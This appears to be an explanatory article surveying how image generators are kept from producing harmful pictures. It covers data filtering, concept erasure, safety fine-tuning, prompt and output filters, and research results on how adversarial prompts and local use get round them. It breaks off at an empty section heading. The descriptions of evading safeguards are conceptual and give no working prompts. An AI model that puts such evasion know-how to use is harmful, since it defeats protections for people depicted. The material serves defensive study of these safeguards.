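# Safety inside the image generator or around it: trained-in safeguards and external filters

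## What can be built into an image generator, and what can be placed around it?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many generators can also alter an existing picture. Some companies keep the generator on their own servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI does with the one inside ChatGPT. Others publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download the generator, run it on their own computers and change it. These generators are called open-weight models.

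Image generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, which include pornography, violence and photographs of real people. A generator with no safeguards can draw on all of this material and combine it into new pictures, such as a sexual image of a real person. Developers have two broad ways to prevent this. They can train or edit the generator's weights so that it does not draw harmful pictures, which is called a trained-in safeguard. Or they can leave the generator as it is and add filters around it that check the prompt beforehand and the picture afterwards. These filters are part of the wrapper, which is all the software and rules around the generator in a service, including accounts, logging and regional settings.

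### One request, from prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator that Stability AI first released in 2022, into three parts. Given a prompt such as "a photograph of a crowded beach", a text encoder converts it into numbers that represent its meaning. A diffusion model then starts from random noise, in a compressed form, and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. Layers known as cross-attention feed the encoded prompt into every step, which steers the result toward a crowded beach. Finally, a decoder expands the compressed result into a full-size picture.

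Left to itself, the diffusion model follows the prompt only loosely. The software therefore asks for two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

guided prediction = empty prediction + α × (prompted prediction − empty prediction)

Because α is greater than 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the words "crowded beach" make. This technique, classifier-free guidance, matters for safety because similar arithmetic can push a picture away from a concept.

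Not all image generators use diffusion. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 did, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generation added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model produces its output in sequence, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. The encoder, generator and decoder are harder to tell apart from outside in such a system, but the operator can still inspect the request that goes in and the picture that comes out.

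Developers can add safeguards at six points on this route. Before training, they can remove harmful pictures from the training data. After training, they can alter the generator's weights, either by safety fine-tuning (further training that teaches it to draw something harmless when a prompt asks for something harmful) or by concept erasure (editing the weights so that it no longer produces a named thing, such as nudity or one painter's style). While the picture forms, guidance can steer each step away from an unwanted concept. A prompt filter checks the request before generation, and an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In a chat product, the chat model may also decline to pass the request on to the generator.

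In ChatGPT, several of these safeguards would have applied to the beach prompt in turn. According to OpenAI's description of the 2025 system, the chat model could refuse first. If it called the image tool instead, classifiers checked the prompt and any picture that came with it. After generation, OpenAI ran classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, and blocked any picture that broke the rules.

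Checking the picture is useful even when the prompt is as innocent as this one. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for image generators and found that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures even for some that seemed harmless. A prompt for a crowded beach could easily produce nudity that nobody asked for, and a filter that reads only the prompt would not catch it.

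The last stage is delivery, when OpenAI attaches provenance metadata and an invisible watermark, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Both help people identify the picture later but don't prevent it from being made.

### Does the safeguard travel with the weights?

Real safeguards can be hard to classify as inside or outside an image generator, and researchers classify them differently. Two properties distinguish most of them. Someone who copies only the generator's weights also gets any trained-in safeguards, and the operator can't change those safeguards without changing the weights. Safeguards in the wrapper aren't copied with the weights, so the operator can change them separately.

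| Safeguard | Where it acts | Travels with the generator's weights? | Changeable without altering them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | Yes | No |
| Safety fine-tuning, concept erasure | In the weights | Yes | No |
| Guidance away from a concept | At each generation step | No | Yes |
| Prompt filter | Before generation | No | Yes |
| Output filter | Before delivery | No | Yes |
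| Chat-model refusal | In the chat model's weights | Only if chat model and generator are one network | Yes, unless they are one network |

In the first two releases of Stable Diffusion, which came out within a few months of each other, Stability AI built its main safeguard into one model and placed it around the other.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced version 1 in August 2022 with a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package", which removed unwanted pictures after generation and whose parameters users could "readily" adjust. The classifier compared each finished picture with stored representations of 17 unsafe concepts and blacked out anything too similar. It was separate from the generator, so the same weights could run with or without it. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all around improved version* reported that people could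 use Stable Diffusion online with content filters or download it and run it locally without restrictions.

Version 2.0 followed in November, "barely three months" later (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). This time the company removed adult content from the training data, a subset of a huge public set of captioned web images called LAION-5B. It used a filter from LAION, the organisation that compiled the set (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*). Everyone who downloaded version 2.0 got the effect of that filter, whether or not they wanted it.

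Many people objected when Stability AI removed nude images from the training data for Stable Diffusion v2. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, a moderator of a community that makes erotic AI art complained that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that users could restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model themselves, and that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model trained on both sexual images and images of children. His second point relies on the fact that a generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training data, so leaving out either kind of image helps prevent it from producing sexual images of children.

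The filter also removed much that was harmless. It "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) conceded, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter, but a looser filter does nothing for a model that has already finished training. Stability AI had to train version 2.0 further on the new selection and release the result as version 2.1. With a separate filter, the same correction would have been a change of threshold. (Version 2.0 had also switched to a new text encoder, so the data filter was probably not behind every change that users noticed.)

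Meng, Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), using the prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion* and automated classifiers to judge the pictures. The classifiers rated 27% of pictures from unprotected version 1.4 unsafe, compared with 21% when the safety checker was on and 24% for version 2.1. For sexual content alone, the checker reduced the figure from 23% to 8%, while version 2.1 produced 15%. On self-harm, version 2.1 was no better than unprotected 1.4, as one would expect from a data filter aimed at adult content. These gains are modest, and the paper promotes a rival method and tests the looser 2.1 filter instead of the original. In the model card for *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, Stability AI claimed only that filtering would "partially mitigate" the problem.

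### The awkward cases

Training-data filtering is easy to classify using the two questions, but the literature disagrees about where it belongs. Meng and colleagues list version 2.1 under external defenses, next to the safety checker. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls data filtering a form of internal alignment in its introduction, then about a page later groups it with filters as a "non-invasive" strategy. The likely reason is that both papers focus on whether a method interferes with a finished model, and data filtering happens before the model is finished. That distinction makes no difference to someone who downloads the weights, because the model they get was still trained without the removed data.

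Guidance during generation is harder to classify. Schramowski and colleagues' method adds a safety term to the guidance calculation, so that each step moves away from a list of inappropriate concepts. It changes no weights and needs no external classifier. An operator can quickly edit the list or drop the term, so by both questions the method belongs to the wrapper. But it runs in the middle of generation, and it works only because the generator has already learned what the inappropriate concepts look like. If a developer completely erased nudity from the weights, the guidance would have no concept of nudity to steer away from. Meng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues class the method as internal for similar reasons.

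Kim and Qi go further and count guidance as a kind of concept erasure, along with systems that use a language model to detect or rewrite suspicious prompts. The language-model systems are prompt filters by the test above. In its narrower sense, "concept erasure" covers only edits to the weights.

Even an edit to the weights can be reversible. Some erasure methods retrain only the text encoder, and Kim and Qi list it as an advantage that the edited encoder can be moved to other generators that use the same type of encoder. The edit comes with the weights, but because the encoder is replaceable, a user with the original could put it back.

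An external filter can itself be a trained model. OpenAI trains its monitor, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, separate from the cards for its generators. Improving such a filter may take a lot of training, but the filter is still external because that training doesn't change the generator. Other checks can be changed by rewriting their instructions. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, OpenAI describes "special-purpose safety prompts" and policy checks by a language model before generation.

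The remaining safeguard is the chat model, whose refusals come from its own safety training. With DALL·E 3, the chat model was separate from the image generator. ChatGPT called the generator as a tool, so anyone with only DALL·E 3's weights would have had no refusals. It is less clear whether GPT-4o's chat model and image generator are separate. OpenAI described image generation as "embedded natively" in the model, but wrote in the same 2025 document that a "primary chat model" decides whether to trigger an image tool, which could describe either one network doing both jobs or two networks. OpenAI did treat the refusals as separable in practice, since it measured its prompt and output blocking both with and without them.

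A more recent variant avoids refusing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about a prompt before drawing and is trained to turn a harmful request into a safe one, which it then carries out. This trained-in safeguard acts before the output filter has a picture to check. Which weights hold the safeguard matters little while OpenAI keeps all of them on its own servers, but it would matter a great deal if OpenAI published one part of the system without the other.

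### What the two camps say, and what the companies do

Researchers who work on concept erasure think filters do not fix the underlying problem. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a filter leaves "the internal knowledge of the model unchanged", so anyone who gets past it can still generate harmful images. They say retraining on clean data would solve this but is prohibitively expensive, so they edit the trained model instead. Wei and colleagues agree that changing the model is more reliable than using filters alone, but still call filters a necessary first line of defense. They report that their own edit cuts harmful content by 80% but somewhat reduces image quality.

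The erasure papers themselves show a weakness in this position. Yin and colleagues start from the finding that specially constructed prompts can recover concepts that earlier methods had supposedly erased. If the knowledge is still in the model, the complaint against filters applies to some degree to erasure too.

Meng and colleagues, who favor external correction, object to the editing. They argue that a diffusion model does not store harmful concepts separately from harmless ones, so removing one damages the other. In their example, suppressing an unsafe concept also spoils the bedroom in the picture. They call this loss of quality the "safety tax". They also reject filters, which they consider easy to evade with adversarial prompts. Their alternative, SafePatch, is a separate network that starts as a copy of part of the diffusion model. They train it on unsafe prompts, each paired with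 a safe picture that keeps the rest of the scene. At every step it adds a correction to the prediction of the original model, whose weights stay frozen. The correction should be close to zero when the prompt is harmless. SafePatch got 7% in the comparison that gave 27% for unprotected Stable Diffusion.

SafePatch works inside the generation process but is still part of the wrapper. It also depends on Meng and colleagues' stated assumption that the attacker can only send prompts to an online service. Someone with the files on their own computer could run the generator without the extra network. The two camps are partly answering different questions, since one is concerned with what remains in the weights and the other with what happens to the pictures.

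Companies that release image generators mostly use both trained-in safeguards and external filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses classifiers to keep explicit material out of the training data, then checks the request, the input pictures and the output. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the open-weight FLUX generators, also combines changes to the model with filters around it. This approach is called defense in depth, a computer security term for using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Every request to OpenAI's generator has to pass through OpenAI's filters, but a user who downloads a FLUX model can run it without any filters and has only the trained-in safeguards to get past.

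## How do safety training and concept removal change the generator, and at what cost?

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In each training step, software adds a random amount of noise to a captioned picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, which is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

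Most trained-in safeguards change either the training pictures or the answer that counts as correct during training. One family of edits skips training and calculates new weights directly.

### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Training-data filtering changes only the pictures the generator learns from. A classifier scores each picture for, say, sexual content. The developer removes every picture that scores above a chosen cut-off and trains the generator from scratch on the rest.

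The classifier's mistakes then affect what the generator learns. The generator still learns from explicit pictures that the classifier misses, and it can't learn from harmless pictures that the classifier rejects, which is how Stable Diffusion 2.0 got worse at drawing people. A stricter filter discards even more. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI whose developers removed every picture with a person in it from the training data. This removes pictures of clothed people along with the nudes.

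Chen and colleagues considered the retraining too computationally demanding for most uses and left filtered models out of their main comparison. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that unwanted concepts often survive the filter anyway. The other three methods start from a finished generator and need far less computation.

### Training the generator to steer away from a word

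The best-known way to erase a concept by fine-tuning is ESD, which dates from 2023. It needs no pictures of the concept, only its name. The developer copies the generator, freezes the original and trains the copy to match a target that the original supplies. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, build their own method on the same target, which in simplified notation looks like this:

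target = ε₀(x, t, ∅) − γ × [ε₀(x, t, c) − ε₀(x, t, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the noise that the frozen original predicts. Its inputs are x, the noisy picture in compressed form; t, the step, which indicates how much noise is left; and a prompt. The prompt is either c, the encoded name of the concept, or ∅, the empty prompt. The part in brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the prediction, which classifier-free guidance would add. ESD subtracts it, and γ, a positive number, sets how much to subtract. Training then reduces the squared distance between the target and ε₁, the copy's own prediction for the same word:

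loss = ‖ε₁(x, t, c) − target‖²

Suppose a noise prediction were a single number instead of thousands. The original model predicts 0.5 for the empty prompt and 0.7 for "nudity", so the word adds 0.2. With γ = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the edited copy learns to predict 0.3 when it receives "nudity". With α = 5, the guidance formula gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5 for the original and 0.5 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.5 for the copy. Guidance therefore moves the original one unit toward nudity and the copy one unit away from it, provided that training has not changed the copy's prediction for the empty prompt.

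Because the steering is now in the weights, it requires no extra term at generation time. Developers can choose which weights to train. Chen and colleagues distinguish ESD-x, which changes the cross-attention layers, from ESD-u, which changes the other layers.

The ESD loss has no term that protects other concepts. Many later methods add one, which penalizes the copy when its predictions for a list of unrelated prompts drift from the original's. They may also replace the subtraction with a harmless stand-in, called an anchor, so that the copy learns, for example, to treat "Barack Obama" as "a man". Pham and colleagues note that methods like these typically take thousands of training steps.

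### Calculating new weights in one go

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, give the standard formula for such a layer:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each region of the unfinished picture produces a query (a row of Q), and each word produces a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The layer scores how well each query matches each key, using d, the length of a key, to keep the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each region receives a mixture of the values in those shares. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what it contributes.

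Both come from multiplying the word's embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder assigns to it, by a matrix of weights. If a developer changes the matrix, the same word has a different effect. Closed-form editing makes this change by solving an equation. Pham and colleagues write the problem, in slightly different symbols, as follows:

choose W₁ to minimize Σ ‖W₁e − W₀a‖² + Σ ‖W₁p − W₀p‖²

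W₀ is the original matrix and W₁ the edited one. The left sum runs over the "erase" set, where e is the embedding of an unwanted concept and a is the embedding of its anchor. This sum is small when, for example, W₁ gives nearly the same output for "nudity" as W₀ gives for an empty prompt. The right sum runs over the "preserve" set and is small when W₁ and W₀ give nearly the same output for each embedding p. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and a computer can solve it exactly without any training. The best-known method of this kind is UCE.

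A made-up example shows why this works and where it goes wrong. Let an embedding be two numbers: (1, 0) for "nudity", (0.8, 0.6) for "sculpture" and (0.6, 0.8) for "anatomy". Let the original matrix be (1, 0), which reads off the first number, so the three words have effects of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The developer wants "nudity" to have an effect of 0 and puts "sculpture" in the preserve set. The solution is the matrix (0, 1.33). "Nudity" now gives 0 and "sculpture" still gives 0.8, as requested. But "anatomy" was not in the preserve set, and its effect rises from 0.6 to about 1.07.

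Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to erase one concept without changing others, but real preserve sets can't list everything either. When the erase and preserve lists grow long enough to conflict, the solution is a compromise between them. Developers can adjust the weight of the preserve sum, but Wei and colleagues note that too little weight spoils image quality and too much leaves the erasure incomplete.

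### Training on matched pairs

Safety fine-tuning trains the generator on examples of what it should draw instead of unsafe content. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applied it to a problem that erasure researchers had mostly overlooked. Recent generators can write legible text inside a picture, and they will put slurs and sexual insults on a sign as readily as a shop name.

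The researchers took 437 offensive words, had a language model supply a harmless word of similar meaning for each, and inserted the words into 218 prompt templates, such as one describing a panda holding up a sign. For each prompt, they generated a picture with the offensive word, then regenerated it with the harmless word while reusing the network's intermediate results, so that the two pictures differed only in the lettering. They trained on 337 of the words and kept 100 for testing.

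In each training step, the software adds noise to the offensive picture and gives the generator the offensive prompt. The correct answer, however, is the harmless picture:

loss = ‖w(t) × [f(noisy offensive picture, t, offensive prompt) − harmless picture]‖²

Here f is the generator's estimate of the finished picture, and the weight w(t) is larger at some steps, mainly those at which the lettering becomes clear. Kumar and colleagues trained only the few attention layers that earlier research had linked to drawing text. When they trained all the attention layers of one kind instead, the method suppressed offensive words much less.

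They claim that the method preserves harmless text, but their own user study casts doubt on that. The share of harmless words that participants could read fell from 83% before the training to 55% after it, a loss of about a third. The training did greatly reduce offensive text. Participants recognized it in 79% of cases before the training and 27% after, and the figure for deliberately misspelled offensive words, which were not in the training data, fell from 76% to 11%.

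The same kind of pair can also feed a preference loss, a technique that comes from training chatbots on human choices between two answers. Instead of a single correct picture, the generator gets a preferred one and a rejected one for the same prompt. For each picture, the software compares the trained generator's noise-prediction error with that of a frozen copy. Call the improvement over the frozen copy the gain. Then:

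loss = −log σ(β × [gain on the safe picture − gain on the unsafe picture])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a difference counts. The loss falls when the generator gets better at producing the safe picture, and also when it gets worse at producing the unsafe one. A preference loss therefore pushes the generator directly away from everything in the unsafe picture, including the harmless parts, unless the two pictures are closely matched. Kumar and colleagues' loss does not penalize producing the offensive picture, which serves only as the starting point.

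### What happens when a developer erases "nudity"

After a developer erases the word "nudity" from Stable Diffusion with one of the methods above, the edited generator usually responds to the prompt "nudity" by drawing a clothed figure or a landscape.

Next, someone types "a woman stepping out of her bath". None of the embeddings that the text encoder produces for these words is the embedding of "nudity". With UCE, the new matrix affects the prompt only as far as the prompt's embeddings overlap with the erased one. With ESD, training covered only the word "nudity". Some of the effect carries over because the encoder gives related phrases related embeddings, but nobody has specified how much.

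Pham and colleagues tested concept removal with the prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, many of which never mention nudity outright. NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts, found 743 in the unedited generator's pictures, 377 after ESD and 253 after UCE. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 128 after ESD, but detections of male genitals rose from 7 to 13 after ESD and to 21 after UCE. These last counts are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the detector makes errors, but they rose after eight of the ten edits compared. A developer who checked only for the most common kind of nudity could easily miss this increase.

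Pham and colleagues blame the use of a single keyword. They argue that a concept covers many descriptions ("a yellow fruit that monkeys love" is a banana), and one word captures only a small part of it. They therefore erased about twenty phrases in varied contexts, such as "nudity man" and "nudity portrait", and ESD's total fell further, to 212, still more than a quarter of what the unedited generator produced.

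Offensive language in a prompt is a poor guide to whether the picture will be harmful. Chen and colleagues scored prompts for offensive language and had three people label each picture the prompts produced. Prompts with low or moderate scores produced safe and unsafe pictures about equally often. Five hundred very offensive posts from the forum 4chan, used as prompts, produced the smallest share of unsafe pictures, 23%, probably because insults and opinions don't describe a scene.

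The formulas don't represent the purpose of a picture, so concept removal damages prompts like "anatomical drawing of the female torso" or "Venus rising from the sea, Renaissance oil painting" in proportion to their overlap with "nudity", as it does the bath prompt. A medical illustrator may get a torso in a shirt, a distorted one, or a perfectly good one. A developer using a closed-form edit can put "anatomical drawing" in the preserve set, as with "sculpture" in the example, but that keeps a working connection from some words to the naked body, which other prompts may be able to use. Erasing a wider range of phrases to block the bath prompt also does more damage to the Venus prompt, and narrowing the range has the opposite effect.

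Methods that learn from unsafe pictures can suppress harmless content along with nudity. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies. SalUn, which trains on both safe and unsafe pictures, reduced the feet, armpits and bellies more. They attribute this to the model having come to associate the whole human body with nudity.

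The usual tests of nudity removal would not reveal harm to art or medicine. A detector that counts exposed breasts treats an accurate image of a nude Venus as a failure to remove nudity. Researchers test for damage to other images with prompts unrelated to nudity, so a legitimate nude either counts against the method or isn't counted at all.

### The cost in ordinary pictures

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested how erasing nudity from an image generator affects the pictures it makes from prompts like "a green banana and a brown dog". They applied sixteen erasure methods, one of them in two variants, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, which check whether a picture has the right objects, colors, numbers and positions. To measure erasure, they used 200 nudity-related prompts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite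 those prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and scored how well the pictures still matched. They measured picture quality with FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, where lower is better.

A selection of their results:

| Method | Nudity prompts erased | Change in composition score (T2I-CompBench++) | Change on the rewritten prompts | FID (original: 17.9) |
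|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign, safety variant | 100% | −5.7% | −41.4% | 18.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

EraseDiff largely destroyed the model's ability to generate images. On GenEval, the share of single requested objects it drew correctly fell from 93% to 6%, and a model this damaged will pass a nudity test because it draws almost nothing correctly. AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts chosen to defeat the erasure, is more worrying because a developer who relied on FID would miss the damage. Its FID is close to the original model's, but it lost more than half of its score for matching colors to objects. FID measures how closely a set of images resembles photographs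 in general, so it can miss a realistic object in the wrong color.

The drop on the rewritten prompts can also be far larger than the drop in composition. ResAlign's safety variant still handles bananas and dogs reasonably well but has lost much of its ability to draw the people in the rewritten prompts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with objects. After ESD erased "gun", the share of successful camera pictures fell from 93% to 68%, and after UCE erased "tench", a freshwater fish, the share of successful goldfish pictures fell from 98% to 60%.

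Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that stronger erasure consistently damages composition, but their table doesn't quite support "consistently". ACE erased nearly everything with no change in the average composition score, and UCE even gained slightly. The averages do hide some losses. ACE's score for placing objects left, right, above or below one another fell by 31%, and UCE got worse at drawing two objects together. But the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already bad at positions. It got only 3.3% of them right on GenEval, so a fall to 2% is a large relative drop but just over one percentage point. The model also dates from 2022, and these results may not carry over to much better generators.

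Chen and colleagues' comparison covered thirteen methods on the same model, but it had a wider target. They erased nudity, violence and horror together, using fourteen keywords such as "corpse" and "distorted face", and tested with four sets of prompts. Several methods that look good elsewhere barely worked. ESD reduced unsafe pictures by 5% to 8%, SPM by 6%, UCE by 26% and MACE by 34%. SalUn managed 64% and AdvUnlearn 71%. (The highest figure, 92%, came from guidance at generation time, which leaves the weights alone.)

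They also tried prompts built to get past the erasure. On these, AdvUnlearn reduced unsafe pictures by 94% and MACE by 85%, while most of the other weight edits stayed below 50%. Both methods suppressed horror less well than nudity, and MACE reduced horror by 60% and nudity by 92%. Chen and colleagues suggest that horror depends on mood and symbolism, so there is no single object or body part to remove. On ordinary captions, MACE had the worst image quality of all thirteen, with an FID of 51 against 18 for ESD-u. The two weight edits that best resisted hostile prompts were therefore each among the more damaging in one of the two studies.

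### Why the numbers disagree

ESD erased 93% of nudity in one of these studies and less than 10% of unsafe content in the other, although both used the same model and drew prompts from the collection that came with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Results from two other studies fall in between. The table shows only results on that collection. The percentages for Pham and colleagues and for Wei and colleagues are calculated from their counts of exposed body parts.

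| Study | What the researchers erased | What they counted | Reduction with ESD | Reduction with UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Nudity, violence and horror | Pictures that a vision model judged unsafe | 6% or 10%, depending on the variant | 23% |
| Pham and colleagues | Nudity | Exposed body parts | 49% | 66% |
| Wei and colleagues | Nudity and violence | Exposed body parts | 74% | 72% |
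| Komaei Koma and colleagues | Nudity | Success on 200 nudity-related prompts | 93% | 93.5% |

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. A picture with a bare shoulder and no breast counts as progress under a body-part detector, but a vision model may still label it unsafe. How much each study tried to remove probably matters more. Chen and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, and they attribute their poor results for fine-tuning to the need to adjust those settings for each concept. This suggests that ESD can work well on one concept that a developer has tuned it for, but much less well on a content policy, which usually lists many. A company can therefore learn little about its own likely results from an erasure percentage without knowing the test set.

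### Newer methods that promise less damage

Three groups claimed in 2026 to have reduced the trade-off, and their tables allow a partial check.

Pham and colleagues say that erasing a range of phrases improves both the erasure and the preservation of everything else. This was true for ESD, where exposed body parts fell from 377 to 212 and FID improved from 14.7 to 14.1, almost the same as the unedited model's score. With UCE, exposure fell from 253 to 196, but the pictures matched their captions less well. With ACE, the strongest method to begin with, both measures got worse, as exposed parts rose from 39 to 49 and FID from 14.6 to 16.0. So the technique improves erasure in weaker methods but doesn't seem to help a method that is already strong.

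Li and colleagues' method also uses many phrasings of a concept, and adds reference pictures so that training can separate a gun from things that only look like one. It preserved neighboring concepts very well. After erasing "gun", they got usable cameras 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the unedited generator, and goldfish survived the erasure of "tench" almost as well. However, they designed this measure and chose the neighbors themselves. The measure also suits objects better than nudity. A camera clearly should survive the removal of guns, but a developer would have to decide whether a Renaissance Venus counts as nudity or as a neighboring concept to preserve.

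Wei and colleagues allow changes only in directions that the preserved concepts hardly use, instead of weighing the preserve set against the erase set. In the two-number example, any change to the matrix in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) leaves "sculpture" exactly as it was. Thousands of preserved captions together use almost every direction, so the researchers set a threshold for how much use is tolerable. The threshold is strict for the shallow layers, which handle texture and edges, and looser for the deep ones.

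This edit preserved quality better than its five rivals, with an FID of 34.9 against 37.8 for the next best and 32.6 for the original. But it left 56 exposed female breasts in the test pictures, while the rivals left between 20 and 39. Further experiments by Wei and colleagues explain why. With the strict threshold in every layer, the total number of exposed body parts was 178 and the FID was 31.3, slightly better than the unedited generator's. With the loose threshold in every layer, exposure fell to 54 and the FID rose to 40.3. The published version falls between the two. Wei and colleagues seem to have found a better trade-off between safety and quality, but a developer still has to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

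All three groups judge general quality by FID or by CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its caption. AdvUnlearn lost a third of its composition score with almost no change in FID, so these claims of low damage need a composition test before a developer relies on them. ACE has done well on such a test, though it lost 15% on the rewritten nudity prompts. Some researchers prefer to attach a separate module instead of editing the generator.

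### Is the concept gone, or only out of reach?

Several research groups have recovered concepts that earlier work had reported as erased. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this, partly because they use "erasure" to mean different things.

Xie and colleagues define erasure as suppressing a concept when the generator runs, whereas machine unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Under this definition, recovering an erased concept shows that the suppression is incomplete, which is not very surprising. Pham and colleagues and Wei and colleagues describe a more ambitious aim, which is to remove the concept or the unsafe knowledge from the model.

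The formulas support the modest definition of concept removal, in which the generator stops responding to a word but may still be able to draw what it names. A closed-form edit changes the two matrices through which the prompt influences the image and leaves the layers that draw skin and limbs unchanged. When the generator could still produce violence in one of their robustness tests, Wei and colleagues explained that the edit weakens guidance from the text, but the generator's internal visual representations may retain what is needed to reconstruct the concept. ESD trains the generator to move away from nudity when given the word, but its loss doesn't require the generator to lose the ability to draw nudity.

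The case that a concept has really been removed rests on how hard it is to recover. Pham and colleagues borrow a distinction between avoidance, where a model has learned to draw something else, and destruction, where it has become unlikely to draw the concept at all. They suspect that erasing a single keyword mostly produces avoidance and that erasing varied phrases comes closer to destruction. When they tried to recover ten erased celebrities, their version scored 15 on a 100-point scale of resemblance, compared with 40 for the ordinary one. However, blocking twenty routes to a concept instead of one would also produce this result. Failed attempts at recovery can show that an erasure is hard to get around, but not that nothing of the concept remains. Measuring how quickly further fine-tuning brings a concept back would be a more direct test.

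Researchers disagree about whether generators store concepts separately. Xie and colleagues note that erasure methods generally assume concepts are at least partly separate inside the model, which would let an edit remove one and leave the rest. Komaei Koma and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues, hold that concepts are entangled. Wei and colleagues examined the layers and found that concepts overlap heavily near the input and are more separate deeper in.

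Nudity may be a particularly bad candidate for removal on either view. A generator that can draw faces, skin, swimwear and marble statues already has most of what it needs to draw a nude, whether or not it has a separate concept of nudity to delete. Removing those abilities as well would make the erasure more convincing, but the generator could no longer draw people.

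## What can a separate filter do, and what does it miss?

Filters leave the generator unchanged, so they avoid the damage that editing its weights can do to unrelated pictures. In the lecture slides *Safety Guardrails for Image Generation Models*, Gong sorts filters by whether they take the prompt, the picture or both as input.

### How a prompt filter decides

The simplest prompt filter blocks any prompt that contains a word on a forbidden list. Operators can predict exactly what it will block, but it ignores meaning. A ban on "naked" blocks a request for stars visible to the naked eye but allows "a woman stepping out of her bath".

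Many filters therefore compare meanings, by measuring how close the prompt's embedding is to the stored embeddings of phrases that the operator considers unsafe. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(p, r) = (p · r) / (‖p‖ × ‖r‖)

Here p is the prompt's embedding and r is that of a stored phrase. The software multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the products and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result, their similarity, is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the prompt's similarity to any stored phrase exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt.

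Some requests are objectionable only because of what they combine. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, give the example of two women pole dancing, which might be acceptable at a party but not in a session of congress. Their system, VALOR, keeps one list of sensitive places and another of inappropriate acts, and flags a prompt that comes close to an entry on each.

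A filter can also compare a prompt with harmless examples. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small network that rearranges the embeddings so that harmful prompts lie near one another and away from harmless ones. Their filter then compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbors in both groups. In principle, a request for a marble nude could pass because it resembles many museum descriptions, even though it is also fairly close to "nudity".

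Developers can also filter prompts without storing phrases. They can train a classifier on prompts that people have labeled safe or unsafe, or they can give a language model a written policy and ask whether the prompt breaks it, as OpenAI does before generating an image. A language model can use grammar and context that a similarity score loses.

### Stable Diffusion's checker, step by step

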